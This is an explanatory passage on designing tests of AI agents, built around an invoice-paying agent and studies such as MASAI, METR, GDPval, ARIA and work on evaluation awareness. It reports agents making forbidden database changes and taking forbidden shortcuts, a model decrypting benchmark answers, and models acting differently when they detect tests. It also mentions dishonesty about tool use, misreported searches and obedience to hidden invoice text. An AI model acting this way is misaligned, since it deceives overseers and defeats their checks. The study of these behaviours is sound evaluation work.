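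Blinding graders is harder when the work is longer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues removed model names from the files that experts graded in *GDPval*, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Those clues could have influenced the grades given by an expert with an opinion about AI.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

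A standard significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if the two error rates were equal. With a small sample, it will rarely find a significant difference, even when the true difference is large. Suppose the agent makes 14 errors on 200 invoices and the clerks make 8 on another 200. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 7.5. It isn't statistically significant, but the agent could still be making 15,000 more errors a year than the clerks.

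In a very large test, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant but still acceptable. With 100,000 invoices on each side and error rates of 4.3% for the agent and 4.0% for the human process, the agent is significantly worse. But the confidence interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, well inside the margin the company has already accepted.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the agent is worse than the clerks by at least the margin, and the agent passes only if the data are good enough to reject that assumption. The testers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the agent's error rate minus the clerks'. The agent passes if the upper end is below the margin of one percentage point. Only the upper end counts, so an agent exactly one point worse than the clerks has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. This is a one-sided significance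 level of 2.5%.

The company also wants a good agent to pass. If it asks for 80% power, an agent with the same 4% error rate as the clerks must have an 80% chance of passing. The two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so for parallel groups the number of invoices on each side is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 6,030

The second pair of brackets contains the variance from the agent's results plus the variance from the clerks'. Suppose the agent makes 253 errors on its 6,030 invoices and the clerks make 241 on theirs. The difference is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9, so the agent passes. With 271 errors it would fail, because the upper end of the interval would be 1.2 points.

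In a paired test, invoices that both sides get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Score each invoice 1 if only the agent is wrong, −1 if only the clerk is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the agent and the clerks are equally accurate, the variance of this score is simply the share of invoices on which one is right and the other wrong. If that share is 5%:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 3,925

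The paired test needs 3,925 invoices in total, compared with 12,060 for parallel groups. The size of the saving depends on how often the AI system and the human process get the same invoices wrong, which here is 1.5% of invoices. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be correct on 7.7% of invoices instead of 5%, and the paired test would need about 6,030. The testers should estimate the 5% from a small trial before relying on it.

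Cluster designs need many more invoices. The company receives about 3,850 invoices a week. If it assigns whole weeks, and results from the same week have a correlation of only 0.002, the design effect is 1 + 3,849 × 0.002, or about 8.7. This raises the requirement to about 52,000 invoices, or 14 weeks, on each side.

All these figures assume that the agent and the clerks are equally good. The agent's error rate in the reconciliation was about 3.5%. If that is its true rate, parallel groups of about 2,520 invoices each would be enough. But an agent with a true rate of 4.5%, which is still acceptable, would need about 25,550 invoices in each group for the same 80% chance of passing. An agent that fails a smaller test may therefore still be good enough, and the company has to decide whether a larger test is worth running.

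### Checking the results early

Managers will want to see results before all the invoices are in. If they check weekly and stop as soon as the agent passes, a bad agent gets several chances to pass by luck. With five evenly spaced checks, an agent exactly at the limit has about a 7% chance of passing instead of 2.5%. With ten, the chance is nearly 10%. Extending a test after a bad result, as in the earlier example of the severe-error limit, causes the same problem.

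Sequential methods allow early looks by making each one harder to pass. In a single test, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors below the margin. Under the O'Brien–Fleming method with five looks, it must be about 4.6 standard errors below at the first look, then 3.2, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.0. This makes it hard to pass early, but raises the maximum number of invoices by only about 3%, to 6,200 on each side. The Pocock method uses a threshold of 2.4 at every look, which makes it easier to pass early but raises the maximum to about 7,400.

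In their basic form, both methods require the company to plan how many times it will look at the results and when. If managers want to watch a live dashboard, the testers can use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that are simultaneously valid at every point in the test.

The company can still stop a test early and reject the agent if it is doing badly. This can't increase the chance that a bad agent passes, but it does make the company more likely to reject a good one.

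### MASAI: AI in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the existing process in Sweden's public screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

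*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the existing process between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This measure counts the cancers that a less careful process would miss.

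The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a margin of 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the interval was just below that limit, so the AI process narrowly passed.

Some accounts overstated the result. ecancer wrote that AI-supported mammography reduces the rate of later diagnoses by 12%. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial doesn't show a reduction, only that any increase is probably smaller than 20%. Whether that is small enough is a matter of judgment. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

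Other results favoured AI more clearly. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (its sensitivity), and in both groups it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites a 29% higher detection rate and 44% less reading work with AI. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The panel considers such cancers a less likely explanation for the increase here, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

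In the trial's earlier analysis, a planned look at the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the investigators reported this as evidence that detection had not declined, rather than as an improvement.

MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so its results can't show how much each contributed. It was also the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results when its final analysis came out, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The expert panel cites other studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, but those studies did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups could explain part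 of the increase.

The software has also changed since MASAI, which used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that installs version 2.1 and keeps MASAI's rule will send a different set of mammograms to a second reader, so it can't assume that the trial's results still apply exactly.

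### METR's trials of AI tools for programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the evaluator METR, compared programmers' work with and without AI. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Listing the tasks beforehand meant that nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into three.

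When AI was allowed, tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the programmers predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. A company that asks its clerks whether the agent saves them time could be just as badly misled.

The programmers reported their own working times and knew which tasks allowed AI. They also recorded their screens, though, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings. The programmers could ignore the AI tools on tasks that allowed them, so the study measured the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it. The result applies to people who knew their code extremely well, fewer than half of whom had used the main tool, Cursor, before. The researchers found evidence that five features of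 the setting contributed to the slowdown and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Such choices leave out work on which AI might help most, though they don't make the comparison unfair for the remaining tasks.

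This problem was much larger when METR repeated the experiment. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. Tasks now took those ten 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR doesn't trust these figures. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken.

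METR thinks programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers and estimated a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, so the 20% indicates how much selection could matter and isn't a best estimate.

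Possible remedies have their own drawbacks. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none (a cluster design with one person per cluster). That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of them from joining and make the results less precise. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of AI users, calls surveys a useful complement but a flawed one, because people find it hard to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

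The invoice company can avoid much of this trouble by running its comparison before clerks get used to the agent. Once they depend on its suggestions, the company may be unable to find a willing control group.

### GDPval: AI graded against professionals

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, compares the work of AI alone with the work of professionals. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

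In the original study by Patwardhan and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in February 2026, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%. With that many ties, equal performance would mean a score of about 60%, and GPT-5.5 is still well above that.

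A preference is also different from an error rate. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's version in about 23% of ratings. In roughly 29%, they considered it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. A win rate, like an average accuracy score, doesn't distinguish serious failures from minor ones.

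Brand and Burnham add that the tasks are unusually tidy. The model receives everything it needs in one message and never has to ask a colleague, search through a messy folder or respond to feedback. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. About 5% of the tasks require a forecast or analysis as of a date that has now passed, so newer models may find the answers online. Little is known about how the graders were told to judge the work or how many graded the later models.

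Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares newer models using Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor will beat another. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, but the gaps between these three are smaller than the uncertainty in their ratings. The ratings are anchored to another AI model at 1600, so they rank models against each other but can't show how any of them compares with a professional.

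In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Mokski and Sarkar compared gains on GDPval with growth in the use of OpenAI's most capable models across types of business department. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no link between the two. Growth in use also wouldn't prove that the work was good.

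### Over-reliance on AI advice

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a professional tried the model first, reviewed its work and redid the task whenever the result wasn't good enough:

Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × professional's time

*w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is better than the professional's. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 finished about 90 times as fast as a professional, but its *w* was 39%, so the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, whose *w* was 12.5%, the process was slower than working without AI. At these times, *w* has to be above about 28% for the model to save more time than the review takes.

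This was calculated without running the process, and it assumes that the reviewer notices every unsatisfactory result. In practice, people often accept a computer's advice when they would have reached a better answer alone, a tendency called over-reliance or automation bias.

An average can hide the errors that wrong suggestions cause. Suppose clerks see the agent's suggestion for each invoice, and the suggestion is wrong on 3.5% of invoices, or 7,000 a year. The clerks would get 40% of those 7,000 wrong if they worked alone, but they get 70% wrong when they see the suggestions.

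| Invoices | Clerks' errors without suggestions | Clerks' errors with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 with a wrong suggestion | 2,800 | 4,900 |
| 193,000 with a right suggestion | 5,200 | 965 |
| All 200,000 | 8,000 | 5,865 |

The clerks make about a quarter fewer errors overall, but 2,100 more on the invoices where the agent is wrong. If those invoices include fraudulent ones, the company could lose money despite the better average. The testers should therefore report results separately for the agent's right and wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions are rare, so the testers will probably have to plant some.

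The order of work also affects what a trial measures. ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, so those results couldn't sway them. MASAI's radiologists saw the software's marks, so the trial's results include any over-reliance on the software as well as any help from it. This makes MASAI's results more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt its process.

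### When a live comparison is too risky

Randomly assigning live invoices to an untested agent would put real money at risk. Even an agent exactly at the severe-error limit of 1 in 1,000 would make, on average, about six severe errors on its 6,030 invoices. In medicine, the same choice could put patients at risk. MASAI could go ahead partly because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

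The company can learn most of what it needs from past invoices. A paired test on 3,925 of them takes no extra time from the clerks and makes no payments. It can't show how the agent would handle suppliers' replies to its questions, because there are no recorded answers to questions the clerks never asked. A simulation can supply replies, but their realism depends on how well people or models write them, and clerks may be more or less careful when they know the money isn't real.

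After a silent run, the agent can prepare live payments that a clerk has to approve. For a random half of the invoices, the clerk first enters her own answer, then sees the agent's and decides what to pay. Each of those invoices gives three answers to grade: the clerk's first answer, the agent's answer and the clerk's final decision. For the other half, she sees the agent's proposal straight away, as she would in normal use. If she catches fewer of the agent's errors in that half, she is probably relying on the proposal instead of working out the answer herself.

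Clerks may still approve some bad payments, so the company can limit the damage by starting with invoices under $500 from suppliers whose bank accounts it has verified. If those go well, it can let the agent pay a random share of them without approval. The results would apply only to small invoices from known suppliers. To support a claim about all 200,000 invoices, the company would have to raise the limit in steps, testing the agent at each step.

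## How the tests cover for one another and where they miss together

The four tests have different weaknesses, so one test may reveal a failure that another misses. The table gives rough judgments of how likely each test is to reveal each of five failures of the invoice agent.

| Failure | Adversarial test | Edge-case test | Reconciliation | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys hidden text in an invoice | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
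| Pays a supplier's former owner after a merger | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Pays the same bill twice under two reference numbers | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Makes somewhat more errors than the clerks | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Repeats a cost-code mistake that the clerks have always made | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

No test is likely to reveal the clerks' old mistake, because the ledger contains it too. Graders comparing the system's output with human work might notice it, but only if they use the company's accounting rules instead of past entries.

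### The chance that two tests miss the same defect

If two tests each miss 20% of defects and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some defects are hard for any tester to find, so both can miss more than that. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that separately written programs likewise tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller extended the result in 1989 to programs written by different methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to ways of finding defects.

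For each defect, let *a* be the chance that the first test misses it and *b* the chance that the second does. If the testers work separately, the chance that both miss that particular defect is *ab*. Averaged over all defects, this gives:

P(both miss) = mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

Cov(*a*, *b*), the covariance of the two miss rates, is the mean of *ab* minus the product of the two means. It is positive if both tests tend to miss the same defects, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. When testers run the same kind of test twice, *b* equals *a* and the covariance becomes the variance of *a*, which can't be negative. A repeat therefore never does better than the independence calculation predicts, and it does worse unless every defect is equally hard to find.

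In the following example, every test misses 20% of defects on average.

| Defects | Share of all defects | First test misses | Similar second test misses | Different second test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the first test | 80% | 5% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Hard for the first test | 20% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Here the variety of tests matters more than their number. If the company adds a test similar to the first, 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, of defects get past both. If it adds the different test instead, 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 2.5%, do. A third test like the first would still let through about 10%, and the company would need ten such tests in all to do better than one of each kind. Even a poor second test that misses 60% of every type of defect would leave 12%, slightly less than the 13% left by a second test like the first.

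The calculation treats all defects as equally important. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formula works if each defect is weighted by how often it makes the program fail, and the company could weight defects by expected losses instead. If the hard defects cause 60% of the expected losses and engineers fix every defect the tests find, two similar tests would leave 38% of the losses and two different ones about 5%.

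Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Some students learned to find faults by reading code, and others by running tests. After exclusions, 27 readers and 36 testers examined two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults. Readers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers missed 48%, but they tended to miss different ones. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of readers missed.

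From these rates, the researchers calculated that two readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults and two testers 30.6%. One reader and one tester would both miss 18.9%, less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent. In one of the two programs the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair still missed the fewest faults. The evidence comes only from students and 16 faults, and the researchers calculated the pairs' results instead of observing pairs at work.

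The invoice company could run a similar experiment by planting 20 known defects in copies of the agent. One copy might ignore credit notes, and another might accept new bank details from emails. If several testers use each method, the company can estimate which defects each method misses and whether the methods miss the same ones. The experiment may underestimate how often the methods miss natural defects, but the company would still learn which two methods overlap most in what they miss.

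### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Two teams' findings also give a clue to how many defects remain. Suppose one team finds 40 defects in the invoice agent, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all defects, its own 30 findings imply a total of 100:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different defects (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain to be found. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag some fish, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch.

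The estimate is usually too low for software because the two teams tend to find the same easy defects. The large overlap makes it look as if each team found a large share of all the defects. Suppose an agent has 100 defects and two teams use the two similar tests in the example above. On average, each team finds 80 defects, and 73 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 80 × 80 / 73, or about 88. The teams have already found 87, so only one defect appears to remain when there are 13.

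If each team is strong where the other is weak, the formula's estimate is too high. Two teams using the different tests would both find about 62.5 of the same defects, giving an estimated total of 102. In practice, estimates are more often too low, because teams often have similar training and read the same advice. The formula also can't count a defect that neither team had any chance of finding, such as one that appears only at the end of the financial year.

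The company should therefore treat the 42 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. Even that minimum is uncertain, because with only 12 defects in common, chance alone could move the estimate by about 30 in either direction. The estimate also depends on how people match the lists. If one team reports "pays the wrong account after a merger" and the other reports "uses old bank details", someone has to decide whether these are the same defect. Counting them as two would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

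### A pilot with three levels of testing

In November 2025, NIST published findings showing how much the results of different tests of the same system can differ. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Each application did one or more of three jobs: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning trips.

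NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed script of prompts, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them as ordinary customers might. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, while the two levels with human testers can reveal effects that nobody anticipated.

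Annotators reviewed 508 dialogues. NIST (2025) combined their judgments with testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts and the trip planner did best on them, perhaps partly because of the prompts themselves. All eight meal prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy or a request for food "the more raw, the better". The trip planner's script asked about one journey to Baltimore, while red teamers tried to make the planner invent landmarks or give impossible directions, such as a driving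 route from San Diego to Honolulu.

Risk scores also depended on who gave them. In field testing, users gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, while annotators gave it 3.56. Users saw more risk than annotators did in the television guide, scoring it 5.00 compared with 3.58. The overall score for each application equals its worst score at any level, so a good result at one level doesn't cancel a bad result at another.

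The pilot is better evidence that test levels can disagree than of how risky any application was. Each script had only three to eight prompts. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. Seven annotators did all the labelling, and in 111 of 964 judgments they couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. After the testing, NIST chose which questions would count towards the scores, and it left measures of uncertainty and the weighting of questions for future work. The pilot also didn't include reconciliation with existing records or comparison with human work.

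### When every test relies on the same grader

Using different tests won't help much if they all share a fault. Suppose the agent runs on the same AI model that writes the invoice company's test cases, supplies the reference answers and grades the results. If that model wrongly applies early-payment discounts to delivery charges, the same mistake will affect the payment, the reference answer and the grade, and the agent could score 100% on any number of such cases.

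Repeating the grading won't reveal a mistake that the grader makes consistently. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service tasks and scored them in several ways. An AI judge that read the transcripts gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but agreed with a check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. In 11 runs the agent made a change to the database that the rules forbade. The judge passed at least ten of these runs, even when given the policy document, and a stronger judge still passed six.

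A simple program caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether a change should have occurred with whether one did. The program checks something much narrower than the judge does, so it can't replace the judge for everything, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Im also tried adding checks inside the agent's workflow, but they did not significantly reduce the forbidden changes, possibly because they worked from a summary that omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication, which led them to reject valid requests. The invoice company could make the same mistake by giving three different checks one summary of each invoice. If the summary leaves out the credit note, all three will approve the full amount.

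Faulty grading software can also affect every result. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined two public rankings of AI agents. On one, a general-purpose agent appeared to trail a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks that involved the database. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the software scored only about half of its runs and stored the rest as failures. Grading those runs closed the gap. In another case, a check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without showing an error.

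Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that the software graded and recording the version of the grading program. If an update changes old results, testers should publish the differences. The invoice company's four tests should also use at least two separate payment records, such as the simulated bank's statement and a copy of the ledger. If both records come from the agent's log, a payment missing from the log will be missing from every test.

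### Test items in the training data

An AI model may also have been trained on the test questions and their answers, since developers train models on large collections of text that may include them. The model can then reproduce a memorized answer without being able to do the work, a problem researchers call contamination.

Agents with web access can find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information online. Its answers have leaked onto the public web through research papers, blog posts and discussions of code, so a model can find them in its search results. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

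The invoice company's records aren't on the public web, but its vendor may have trained the agent on them during an earlier trial. This could distort three of the four tests, because the replay, the edge cases taken from past mistakes and the paired comparison with clerks all use last year's invoices. Suppose the vendor trained the agent on 30% of the test invoices, and the agent gets 0.5% of those wrong but 6% of the ones it hasn't seen. Its measured error rate would be 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 6%, or about 4.4%, which is within the company's limit of 5%. On next year's 200,000 invoices it would make 12,000 errors, about 3,300 more than the measured rate implies.

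The testers can look for contamination by comparing the agent's error rates on invoices from before and after the vendor last had access to the company's data. If the rate jumps from 1% to 6% at that date and the mix of invoices hasn't changed, a likely explanation is that the agent had memorized earlier invoices. The safest final test uses only invoices that arrived after the vendor delivered the agent.

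### When the agent recognises a test

A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which fresh invoices don't solve. The invoice agent could recognize a test from invented suppliers, an unusually neat inbox or a simulated bank. If it then becomes more careful, all the tests that share those signs may give the same false reassurance.

Current models can recognise most tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real conversations. It identified 98.9–100% of the runs from six kinds of conventional test, but mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were among the most obvious clues.

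A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it during the work. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to tempt it into scheming, 1.2% of runs designed to tempt it into cheating and none of the runs that tested its abilities. These figures may be too low, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 says that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell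 whether the safety results make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

Several experiments have measured how models' behaviour changes when they are told that they are being tested. *WARP* examined 4,608 runs in which web-browsing agents faced hidden instructions. On one of its four benchmarks, adding a sentence that identified the task as a test cut the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated sentence of the same length did not. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Telling the models that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

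OpenAI found the opposite pattern in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

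Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference to scores. Naming the test's real objective moved scores substantially in one direction, and naming a false objective moved them substantially in the other. The line in the Fable experiment said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which may explain why it had such a large effect. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a study of an open-weight model, found a similar pattern. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety.

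What the invoice agent infers about a test's objective could affect how it handles a supplier's account that the ledger marks as on hold. It may ignore the hold if it infers that the test measures whether it finishes every payment, or stop even after a clerk has lifted the hold if it infers that the test measures caution. In either case, the result would not show how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

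Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the effect of a model's beliefs about its grader more directly. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, in three steps:

1. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty.
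2. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a task that required a forbidden tool, after the model had promised not to use it.

The belief the researchers had instilled strongly affected honesty in versions from late in the training run but had little effect in early ones. The result shows how a model can pass an honesty test only because it believes the grader rewards honesty, a problem that more tests of the same kind would not expose. It doesn't show that released models behave this way, because developers add safety training before release.

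### How far real traffic avoids the problem

The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested. The most direct way to make a test realistic is to use real traffic. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had the model being tested write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replays as tests, nearly the same share as for real conversations (5.38%).

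The replays also helped to predict how models would behave after release. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, predictions from the replays got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, while predictions from deliberately difficult prompts got it right in seven. But the replays were not clearly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

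The largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real system. GPT-5 graded the models both before and after release, so if it missed some misbehaviour both times, the forecast and the later measurement could agree and still be wrong.

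An agent that uses tools is harder to replay because the tools' outputs depend on the state of the outside world. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools in internal OpenAI coding tasks. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code from that time, examples of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. The invoice testers could use the same judge to compare their simulated bank with recorded replies from the real one.

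A silent run on live invoices should remove most of the clues in the inputs. The 5% figures don't prove this for invoices, because the ChatGPT study excluded conversations with attached files. Real traffic contains few attacks and may contain no examples of a rare failure. The testers can partly fill this gap by adding realistic fake invoices to the agent's copy of the live queue, where they can't trigger a real payment.

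The silent run can still give the agent a clue that it is being tested. If the testers replace its copy of the ledger every night, the agent may find on Tuesday that the ledger lacks the payments it noted on Monday. Clearing the notes each night would remove the mismatch, but the testers would then miss any instruction that the agent stores one day and obeys weeks later.

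## Two releases in which the tests pointed different ways

Two AI systems in public use in 2026 did well on one kind of evidence and badly on another. In Utah, physicians mostly agreed with an AI that renews prescriptions, but security researchers manipulated a related chatbot and critics said the AI lacked important medical information. Waymo's driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but California barred them from its freeways.

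### How Utah staged the release

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic, a telehealth company. The law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals, but a state office can waive rules for a limited time to let companies test new technology. The system handles renewals of about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

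The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then either recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

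1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

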